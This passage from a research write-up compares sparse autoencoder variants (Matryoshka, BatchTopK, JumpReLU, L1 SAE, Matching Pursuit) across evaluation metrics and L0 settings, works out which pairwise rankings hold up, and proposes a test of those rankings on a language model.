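The rank correlation tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. At an L0 of 20, tau is 0.4 between the rankings by F1 and MCC, −0.2 between those by F1 and explained variance, and 0 between those by MCC and explained variance.

Six of the ten pairwise orderings hold under all four conventions. Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each beat both the L1 SAE and Matching Pursuit. Matryoshka also beats JumpReLU every time, but at an L0 of 20 its lead in MCC is only 0.002, about as much as the scores vary between runs, so that pair counts as a tie. If explained variance were added to the conventions, only the three orderings that place Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU above the L1 SAE would remain.

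The result also depends on how the benchmark designer chooses L0. If each variant can use whichever of the two values works better for it, Matryoshka beats the other four on both F1 and MCC. That rule is reasonable for comparing what the variants can achieve, but someone working on a language model has no ground truth for finding the best L0.

Fewer orderings hold as more conventions are added. When strengths vary widely, the L1 SAE has the highest MCC, so the three orderings that place another method above it fail. With 16,384 latents and the original training recipes, all six orderings fail, because the L1 SAE and Matching Pursuit both have a higher MCC than the other three methods.

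One can therefore fairly claim from these data that Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU learn better latents than the L1 SAE and Matching Pursuit at a width of 4,096 and on the standard settings. To test whether this carries over to a language model, a researcher could write down the six pairwise orderings as predictions, then train all five variants on the model from several random starting points, with a frozen version of each. A prediction would pass only if the predicted winner led by more than the noise and also clearly beat its own frozen version.
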